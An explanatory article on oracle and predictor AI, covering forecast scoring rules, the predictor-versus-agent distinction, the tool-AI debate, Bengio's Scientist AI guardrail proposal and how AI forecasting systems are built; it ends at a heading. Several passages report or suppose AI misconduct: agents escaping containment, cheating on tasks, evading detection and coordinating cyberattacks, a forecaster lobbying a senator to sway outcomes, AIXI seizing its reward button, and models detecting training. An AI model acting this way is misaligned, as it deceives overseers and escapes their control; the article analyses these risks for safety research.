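# Oracle AI: Machine Prediction, Its Accuracy, and Its Use in Decisions

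## What an oracle AI is and how forecasts are scored

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. People decide what to do with the answers. Many questions worth asking are about the future, and the natural way to answer them is with a probability.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked a commercial system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as the common cold would halve by 2040. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end these infections. The system split the research among three helper programs and returned 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes at a cost of eight dollars. Its explanation was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work had failed, and few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. A rival system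 from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question's wording.

The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three could have used the same public material. Nobody will know the outcome before 2040. If infections did halve, that alone would not refute the 7% forecast, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen.

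The word "oracle" makes it easy to misread such a number because it combines the separate ideas of a restricted role, a level of accuracy, and certain knowledge of the future. A program that replies "50%" to every question has the role of an oracle but is worthless. A pocket calculator has the same role within arithmetic and is almost never wrong. No forecaster, however accurate, knows the future with certainty. Before the toss of a fair coin, the best available forecast of heads is 50%.

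### Where the idea comes from

pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2024), in *Oracle AI*, an article in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, credit the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An early and much-cited treatment is by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and they worried that a system far above it could steer the future by flawed goals. A general solution had proved harder than expected, so they examined a narrower one: an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Their verdict was that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI and would still be potentially dangerous.

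That definition sets no level of ability, though later usage often does. pedrochaves and colleagues describe an oracle as superintelligent, and Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly reserves the word for question-answerers that outperform humans in every domain. The 2012 wording is more useful because it separates role from ability. This makes it easier to say that a forecaster that costs eight dollars a question and a hypothetical superintelligence can share a role but raise very different concerns.

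*Superintelligence* compares the oracle with three other types of AI: the genie, the sovereign and the tool. As Katja Grace (2014) summarizes the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. For someone who wants fewer colds, an oracle would estimate whether a given vaccine will work. A genie would develop the vaccine when told to, then stop. A sovereign would have a standing mandate over public health and choose its own projects. The usual example of a tool is Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. The example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *Tool AI*, he coined the term while proposing tools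 as a safer path than agents.

The types overlap. A genie that is only commanded to answer questions behaves as an oracle, and an oracle that gives step-by-step instructions can substitute for a genie. Bostrom therefore distinguished the types by the safety precautions that suit each one, rather than by what each could ultimately bring about. Engineers can seal an oracle inside an isolated computer and restrict its output to a yes, a no or a probability, which they cannot do with a system whose job is to act in the world.

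Bostrom did not think this necessarily made the oracle the safest choice. An oracle could give enormous power to whoever controls it, whereas designers could in principle build a sovereign that gives no person special influence. A machine serving as an oracle might also be either a tool or an agent that has its own goals but can act only through its answers.

The kind of oracle that matters most for forecasting is what pedrochaves and colleagues call a predictor, a system that takes in a body of data and outputs a probability distribution over what data may come next. Safety researchers are still working on the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which its designers would train explicitly not to be an agent, and presents it as a continuation of older oracle proposals. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026),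 puts a predictor inside a separate program that handles searches and other operations.

### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor's usefulness depends on how accurate its probabilities are, so its users need a way to score them. Meteorologists did much of the early work on this because they issue forecasts every day and soon find out what happened.

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that either will or will not happen by a set date. Someone must be able to decide afterwards whether it happened. Forecasters call this official decision the question's resolution, and they try to write down the criteria in advance. The question about colds shows how difficult that can be. Halving colds could mean halving the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. The US has no routine count of colds across its population, and the pandemic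 distorted the years that would serve as a baseline. FutureSearch's system listed measurement among its reasons for a low probability, since infections could fall by half without anyone being able to show it.

Given a stack of resolved questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration belongs to a long record and never to a single forecast. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so that the events that go on to happen had received higher probabilities than those that did not. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, lists both among nine attributes of a good forecast. (Its name for calibration is "reliability", and it uses "resolution"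 for something else, the sorting of occasions into groups with different frequencies of the event.)

A forecaster can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts that put its chance below 20%, and 50% of those that put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could therefore tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their calibration was poor because "at least 80%" meant an even chance in practice. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

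A forecaster can be well calibrated and still uninformative, a failing that is easy to overlook. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over the years these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance. But they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, because they only report the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. A claim that an AI system is "well calibrated" is therefore weak evidence on its own that its forecasts are useful.

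### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both qualities. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability of each event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Brier's 1950 version added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and have to be halved to compare them with modern ones.

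The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forecaster gave the event probability *p*, the score is ln *p* if the event occurred and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. Some papers, including *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008), put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.

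If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the log score is ln 0.8 = −0.223. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.64 and −1.609.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
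| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

The Brier and log scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. A forecaster who states 99% and is wrong does a little worse on the Brier score than one who stated 80%, and far worse on the log score. A single wrong forecast of 100% adds at most one point to a Brier penalty, but its log-score penalty is infinite, so no later forecasts can make up for it. Which rule is preferable depends on how much one minds confident mistakes.

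Under either rule, the score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If US infections do not halve by 2040, FutureSearch's 7% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.005 and Preseen's 8.8% will earn 0.008, but we could learn almost nothing from that difference about which system is better.

Over many questions the score does separate forecasters, as the rainy town shows. Suppose half its days are unsettled, with a 50% chance of rain, and half are fair, with a 10% chance, which gives the same 30% overall. Suppose also that two more forecasters can tell the unsettled days from the fair ones.

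| Forecaster | Says on unsettled days | Says on fair days | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Discriminating and calibrated | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Discriminating but overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Telling the days apart improves the score by 0.04, but overconfidence on the unsettled days worsens it by 0.08. The overconfident forecaster therefore scores worse than one who always gives the base rate, despite knowing more about the weather. The forecaster's final score of 0.25 is what a person would get by saying 50% every day.

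### Why a proper rule rewards honesty

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was responding to a practical complaint. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their scores than to predict the weather. They could ignore the scoring system or game it by issuing forecasts they did not believe. They needed a scoring rule that gave them no reason to misreport their beliefs.

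A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they truly believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. By the forecaster's own lights the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the squared term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while a report of 1 has a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Understating the belief worsens the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount.

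The log score is also proper. With the same belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected log score of −0.611, and reporting 0.9 gives −0.765.

A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. Jolliffe and Stephenson compare these rules with a linear score, which takes the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Lower scores are better, so the linear score rewards exaggeration. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting 1 when their belief is above one half and 0 when it is below. A developer who trained an AI forecaster on that score would be training it to report 0 or 1 instead of the probability it had estimated.

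A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs, but those beliefs may still be badly mistaken. That incentive can also fail when people act on the forecast, because properness assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event.

Proper scores have no fixed value that marks "no skill". Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a proper rule which averages the scores of individual forecasts cannot give every constant forecast the same expected score. In the rainy town, "30% every day" scores 0.21 and "50% every day" scores 0.25, although neither forecast separates rainy days from dry ones. The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. In the Joint Working Group's example, anyone can score almost perfectly by forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A Brier score is therefore close to meaningless unless it is compared with the scores of other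 forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Superforecasters

AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a tournament on world events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, graded them by Brier score and named roughly the top 2% each year superforecasters. As a group, they kept their lead in later rounds, which luck alone would not explain. The forecasting website Metaculus has a comparable group called Pro Forecasters.

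Hiring a team of such people costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander judged in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat these people on traditional questions, mostly ones like who will win the next election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. Skill at these questions, in a person or a machine, is weak evidence of being able to predict the number of colds in 2040.

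## How prediction differs from agency

Developers fit a predictor so that its probabilities match what happens. An agent chooses actions based on the results it expects from them. The two can share most of their parts, which is why people disagree about how much safer a predictor is than an agent.

Suppose a predictor takes some information *x* and returns a probability. Its developers have *n* past cases, each with its information and its outcome *y* (1 or 0). They adjust the predictor's internal settings, θ, to make its errors as small as possible. With the Brier score as the measure of error, they are looking for

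$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_\theta(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

where "arg min" means the settings that give the smallest value. Nothing in the formula depends on what people do after they read a forecast.

An agent has a set of actions to choose from and some way of valuing outcomes. For each action *a*, it multiplies the value *U* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

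$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,U(o)$$

The term do(*a*) means that the agent takes the action, which can require a different probability than merely observing the action would. Few real agents compute this sum explicitly, but many have learned by trial and error to behave roughly as if they did.

Both formulas describe a search for the best candidate, so optimizing something does not make a system an agent. A better test is to change the consequences of an answer without changing whether it is true. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a cold vaccine is to pass its trial, and the government will give the manufacturer a grant if the answer is above 50%. The money will arrive too late to affect the trial. A predictor gives the same probability with or without the grant, but an agent that values the manufacturer's profits has a reason to answer 51% even if the evidence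 points to 20%.

Agency also comes in degrees. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it depends on intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot act on the world.

### Four hard cases

A weather model is a predictor even when its forecasts have large effects. It calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from today's measurements, and its developers tune it by comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. A hurricane forecast may cause a city to evacuate, but the model does not factor the evacuation into the storm's path.

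A chess program's position evaluator takes an arrangement of pieces and estimates which side will win. On its own, it is a predictor. If a programmer puts it inside a program that tries every legal move, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one, the whole program is an agent within the game. The evaluator is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from its code alone whether it was helping a commentator or playing a match. An agent also doesn't need a visible search of this kind. A neural network can learn to propose a strong move instantly, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts as implicit planning.

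Language models are harder to classify as predictors or agents. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. It therefore predicts what a writer would say, which may differ from what is true. Writers also have goals, so an accurate continuation of their text can be a plan for achieving one. If a program carries out whatever the text proposes, the model and the program together behave like an agent, even though the model has only predicted words.

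Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. This selects outputs for their effect on a person, which is much closer to the agent's formula than the predictor's, so a modern chatbot is a poor example of a pure predictor.

An AI forecaster that searches the web and runs code before answering is both a predictor and an agent. It chooses each search for the information it expects to get, so it is an agent by the definition above, though a narrow one. Its final probability is still a prediction. If it can only read pages, and its developers score only that probability, its searches can do little except change the information it uses to make the prediction. If it also had an email account, it could try to improve its score by influencing the outcome. For example, if asked whether a senator will withdraw a bill, it could write to the senator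 to try to sway the decision. Whether a system would learn to do this depends on its training, but developers can easily check whether it has this kind of access and remove it.

### From predictor to agent in four steps

The chess program suggests a general worry, that anyone who has a good enough predictor almost has an agent. The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor gives accurate probabilities of the outcomes of each possible action.
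2. Something proposes actions.
3. Something ranks the outcomes.
4. A program carries out the action with the best expected outcome.

Together they amount to a short loop:

```
repeat:
    situation = observe()
    options = propose_actions(situation)
    for each action a in options:
        score[a] = sum over outcomes o of
                   P(o | situation, do(a)) * value(o)
    carry_out(option with the highest score)
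```

The predictor supplies only the term P. Suppose a health agency wants fewer colds and has three options. The table shows invented figures for each option's cost and for the chance that colds halve if the agency chooses it. The last two columns give each option's score, in millions of dollars, under two views of what halving colds is worth.

| Option | Cost ($m) | Chance that colds halve | Score if halving is worth $1,000m | Score if halving is worth $400m |
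|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund a vaccine | 50 | 10% | 50 | −10 |
| Subsidize a nasal spray | 5 | 4% | 35 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 3% | 30 | 12 |

The predictions are the same under both valuations, but the loop funds the vaccine under the first and does nothing under the second. So the predictor is neutral between the choices, and its predictions can be used as easily for one goal as for another.

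The first premise requires more predictive ability than present forecasting records show. A system may be good at estimating whether an event will happen but bad at estimating what would follow if someone intervened, because the intervention may have no precedent. The loop also makes errors worse by selecting for them. Suppose a thousand proposed remedies are all useless, so the chance of halving colds stays at 3% with each one. If the predictor's estimates range from 1% to 6%, the loop will pick a remedy that the predictor put at 6%. A predictor whose errors average out over a list of questions can therefore give bad guidance when a program acts only on its most favorable answers.

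Proposing actions is easy for a choice among three policies but hard for long plans. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to score one by one, and nearly all of them are useless. Much of the skill therefore has to be in proposing plans worth scoring. Language models have made this much easier because they have learned from many human plans and can suggest sensible ones.

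An agent has to rank outcomes, but the ranking can be as crude as profit or votes, so this requirement does little to prevent someone from building an agent. It is a large obstacle to building a safe agent, because it is very hard to write down a ranking that captures everything people care about.

A few lines of code are enough to make a trade or send a message. An official who follows every recommendation without checking it also turns the system's advice into action, as well as a program would.

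The argument correctly describes what someone could build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could turn its own Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal, acting on the answer, feeding back the observations, and repeating. The step from predictor to agent is short for tasks with few options and a ready measure of success, such as trading, and longer for tasks where planning is the hard part. In either case someone has to take that step, and the argument gives no reason to think that a predictor would add the other three parts by itself.

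### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky's 2012 case for tools relied on separating the calculation of the best action from its execution. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage from his critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity P, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and some alternatives.

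Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software. IBM's question-answering system Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers and their scores. Google Maps has nothing to gain from tricking the driver, and he thought it was a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He also expected a very capable tool to help enough with thinking about AI safety to make much of the earlier theoretical work unnecessary.

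A tool in this sense is closer to an agent than a pure predictor is, because it already predicts, proposes and ranks plans, and only the execution is missing. Its safety therefore depends entirely on the person who reads the display. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post on Karnofsky's distinction, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any reader would reject the first plan, but flaws that the reader can't see are harder to guard against. A plan for a national economy has millions of consequences, and a readable summary has to leave out nearly all of them. Whatever produces the summary must choose which ones matter to the reader, and it may choose badly.

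Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012. He described Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle and argued that it would have its own dangers. He also complained that people who proposed safe designs rarely specified them exactly enough for anyone to find the fault. He made an exception for the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had mathematically defined an ideal agent called AIXI. Because the definition was exact, Hutter could see, after discussions with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. Yudkowsky added that safety specialists would still be needed to judge proposals such as tool AI.

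Some readers took Yudkowsky to mean that there would be no real difference between informing users and manipulating them if a tool were sufficiently powerful. This is plausible for a system that searches for the explanation most likely to make a person accept a plan, because it would choose words by their effects. It is much less plausible for a route planner or a forecaster that returns one number. Yudkowsky's reply showed that some tools would be dangerous but did not establish how many.

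Yudkowsky had earlier made a broader argument, in an essay that pedrochaves and colleagues summarize. He argued that there are many possible beliefs and few correct ones, so an oracle must have some process that selects the correct ones. In his view, that process has the goal of correct belief, and more computing power would serve the goal, so an oracle could have a reason to turn everything around it into computers. But a process can select correct beliefs without having a goal. The process that fits a weather model selects a few good settings from a vast number of bad ones by comparing predictions with records, and acquiring computers is not one of the options it compares. A system could still develop goals through training, but that claim needs a separate argument.

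The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a different argument against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. He accepted that people could build them but argued that they would lose to agents, for two reasons.

One reason to let a system act, rather than only advise, is economic. People want results more than advice, just as they would rather be at their destination than have good directions. Human approval is slow. If human review takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. The reviewer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, Branwen writes, victories increasingly came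 from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of 1,000 doses, and each test shows only whether a given dose is enough. A researcher who chooses each dose based on the last result can halve the range every time and find the threshold in about ten tests. Someone who receives results for random doses may need hundreds. Branwen's most striking example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer.

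The economic argument is the stronger of the two, because much of the evidence for the other depends on a very broad definition of "action". Branwen counts it as an action when a network concentrates on some parts of its input, but a network that does this can still be a pure predictor by the test of the vaccine grant. AlphaGo is a better example because its moves changed the data it learned from. But it could play as many games as its developers' computers allowed, whereas nobody can rerun an election. For forecasting world events, the useful actions are mostly searches for information, which is very different from pursuing goals in the world. The trivial proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, and doesn't show whether an agent that could only answer questions would choose to do so.

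The economic forecast also had critics. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He described it instead as a collection of services, each for a limited task, and expected these services to be competitive.

### What the spread of agents shows

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, said that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", as Fortune (2026) reported. Agents have since become much more capable. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to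 avoid detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

This is good evidence that people will build agents when they can, and that Karnofsky was wrong if he expected tools to remain the normal form of advanced AI. It is much weaker evidence about predictors, because companies deliberately trained these systems to carry out tasks and connected them to software that let them do it. No weather model or chess evaluator became an agent in the process. Developers generally started with models that imitate human text and rewarded them for completing tasks, rather than following the four steps above, which start with a calibrated predictor of consequences and run it in a loop.

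The same history counts somewhat against the claim that intelligence requires agency. Language models acquired a surprising range of abilities from predicting text, before anyone trained them extensively to act. Branwen drew a different lesson from OpenAI's GPT-3. It imitated agents so well from prediction alone that he took more seriously the idea that a tool might contain dangerous planning. It seems right both that prediction can produce more abilities than the critics of tools expected and that predicting human text is an unreliable way to get a system with no trace of human goals.

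### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' February 2025 proposal starts from that second lesson. They want to keep the intelligence of present systems while limiting their ability to act in the world and their goal-directedness, and they argue that both usual training methods make this harder. Training a system to imitate people can reproduce human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for results encourages it to find unintended ways of getting the reward. Their alternative, Scientist AI, has two main parts.

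The first is a world model that generates theories to explain the data. If reported colds fall, for example, one theory might be that fewer people caught colds, and another that fewer people went to a doctor. The model gives each theory a probability based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data.

An inference system then answers questions from these theories. It does not pick the most likely theory and ignore the others. It takes the answer that each theory implies and averages them, giving more weight to more probable theories:

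$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{data})=\sum_{\text{theories}}P(\text{answer}\mid\text{theory})\,P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})$$

If a theory with 80% probability implies a 5% chance that colds will halve, and a competing theory with 20% probability implies a 15% chance, the overall chance is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. Including the less likely theory protects against overconfidence.

Neither part needs a goal in the world. The data and the starting probabilities determine the right answer, and the system only has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues infer that more computing power should make the system more accurate and safer, whereas more power makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. As a further precaution, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist, so that its answer could not affect the events being predicted.

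The proposal has three intended uses: helping human scientists, helping to build smarter AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. A guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a guardrail predictor that keeps no memory between questions, which would make it hard to pursue a plan across many answers.

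The claim that the two parts need no goals is convincing for the ideal calculation. But nobody can do that calculation exactly for the real world, so a neural network has to approximate it, and what matters in practice is what that network would learn.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) announced its launch that June. Its main theoretical result, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), is a safety argument about how to train a predictor without giving it a stake in what happens.

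One step is to rewrite the training data. If a manufacturer claims on its website that a nasal spray prevents half of all colds, the data would record the claim with its date and source. "The spray prevents half of all colds" becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The predictor has to give that statement a probability that helps explain the manufacturer's claim, any trial results and rivals' claims. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. It is meant to let users ask what is true, whereas an ordinary language model might report what people would write.

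The other step is a training rule called consequence invariance. Developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but they must never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after someone used its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains in plainer terms that people can inspect the separate code that handles the predictor's searches.

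A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

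Since the predictor is checking itself, a dangerous one would have to understate the risk of its own answers. The central theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

Before training favors any of the predictors that could arise, they can be sorted into groups with the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

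These numbers are illustrative, and the bound is only as good as the reasons for thinking that both quantities are small. The reason to expect a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a catastrophe required the predictor to understate the risk on 30 separate checks, and each error had an independent 50% chance, all 30 would occur about once in a billion times. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made the general claim that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But a neural network's errors are not independent, and a single fault in how it represents danger could cause all 30. The reason to expect a small *C* is that consequence invariance removes any direct reward for being dangerous. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some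 feature that it does reward, and the theorem assumes that this effect is limited.

Bengio and colleagues also point out gaps in consequence invariance. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the direction. The formal rule treats futures alike if they were equally likely at the outset, so a predictor that satisfies it cannot steer the number toward +5 from both above and below. It could still hold the number at zero, because doing so treats up and down equally. The rule also applies to the training process, so the resulting predictor may still have lopsided errors.

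The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The four-step argument still applies to those agents. The theorem also measures safety by what one could infer from the data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would go unnoticed. Someone has to specify the harm, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that doing so well enough to withstand a determined optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The guardrail also treats silence as safe, which it would not be for a hospital waiting for a warning. Finally, the network might contain information that it never expresses in words. The design reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by requiring the network to state the intermediate claims behind an answer and give each one a probability.

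There is little practical evidence so far. The safety case sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method, and it proposes experiments without reporting any. LawZero has published experiments on a related question, though they do not test whether Scientist AI works. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained, which would make it harder to judge the model by its behavior during training.

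Critics also doubt that the project can keep up. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, far less than leading companies spend, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, still describes the system as under construction. A guardrail would have to analyze the best agents' plans well enough to recognize a harmful one, though it would not have to match those agents at everything they do.

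## How AI forecasting systems work and are trained

Most AI forecasters today are ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's searches, collects several forecasts from it and calculates a final probability. Some developers also train the model on questions whose outcomes are known.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and well-documented system. Its dataset includes a question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. The question opened on April 17, the day a frozen valve stopped a launch attempt. SpaceX already had its launch license, and Elon Musk had written that the company would try again in a few days.

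### From the question to a first estimate

A forecaster has to start with the resolution criteria. The Starship question would resolve Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power by the end of April 30, so a forecaster had to estimate the chance of a launch, whether or not the flight succeeded. The rocket lifted off on April 20 and blew up about four minutes later, but the question still resolved Yes. Halawi and colleagues' prompt tells the model to restate the question in its own words before forecasting, which makes a misreading less likely.

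The system also needs news, so the model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for each. For the Starship question, the searches might cover the valve repair, the weather and the license. Halawi and colleagues added the sub-questions because direct queries were too narrow. For an election, a direct query finds polls, while sub-questions also find news about campaign money and the economy. A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discards the irrelevant ones and summarizes the rest. The forecasting model gets the 15 most relevant summaries.

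It then writes arguments for both outcomes, weighs them and makes a first estimate. Finally, it checks whether the estimate is too confident and compares it with a base rate, which here might be the share of rockets that launched within two weeks of a cancelled first attempt.

Halawi and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. The table gives Brier scores on 914 test questions. "Fine-tuned" means they trained one of the models further on examples of good forecasts.

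| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model with a simple prompt | 0.208 |
| Full reasoning prompt, no news, no fine-tuned model | 0.206 |
| The same with news | 0.186 |
| Full system, with news and a fine-tuned model | 0.179 |
| Combined forecast of the human crowd | 0.149 |

Most of the improvement came from news, and the elaborate prompt had almost no effect by itself. That makes sense for a question like the one about Starship, because a model with no news from April 2023 could only guess from general knowledge about rockets.

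The 2024 system wrote its search queries before reading anything, whereas newer systems search in a loop and choose each query based on the last result. If an article mentions a frozen valve, the model can look up how long a repair takes. This agentic search is one of the main parts of the system that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. Many systems can also run code, for instance to calculate a base rate from a list of past launches.

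Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models with and without tools for searching, reading and calculating. The tools improved the average Brier score of all 12. Forecasts made with tools also got better as an event unfolded, from an average of 0.670 in the first third of its life to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts made without them stayed flat. (These scores use Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

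### Weighing the evidence one item at a time

In most systems the model reads all the evidence together and gives a probability, so nobody can tell how much each item contributed. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model judges how strongly each item supports each possible answer, without seeing the other items. An ordinary program then turns these judgments into numbers and combines them with a base rate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

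Suppose the base rate for Starship is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If news of a launch license is three times as likely when a launch is coming as when one isn't, the odds triple to 2 to 1. If Musk's message is twice as likely when a launch is coming, the odds double to 4 to 1, or 80%. A user who doubts the message can remove it, which lowers the forecast to 67%.

This arithmetic works only if the items are independent once the outcome is fixed. If three newspapers reported the same message and the program counted each report separately, the odds would reach 16 to 1, or 94%. LEAP therefore groups items with a common source and keeps one from each group. Given the same evidence, LEAP beat the usual method on most measures of accuracy and calibration. It still depends on the model to identify articles that share a source, which is often hard to do from the articles alone.

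### Combining several forecasts

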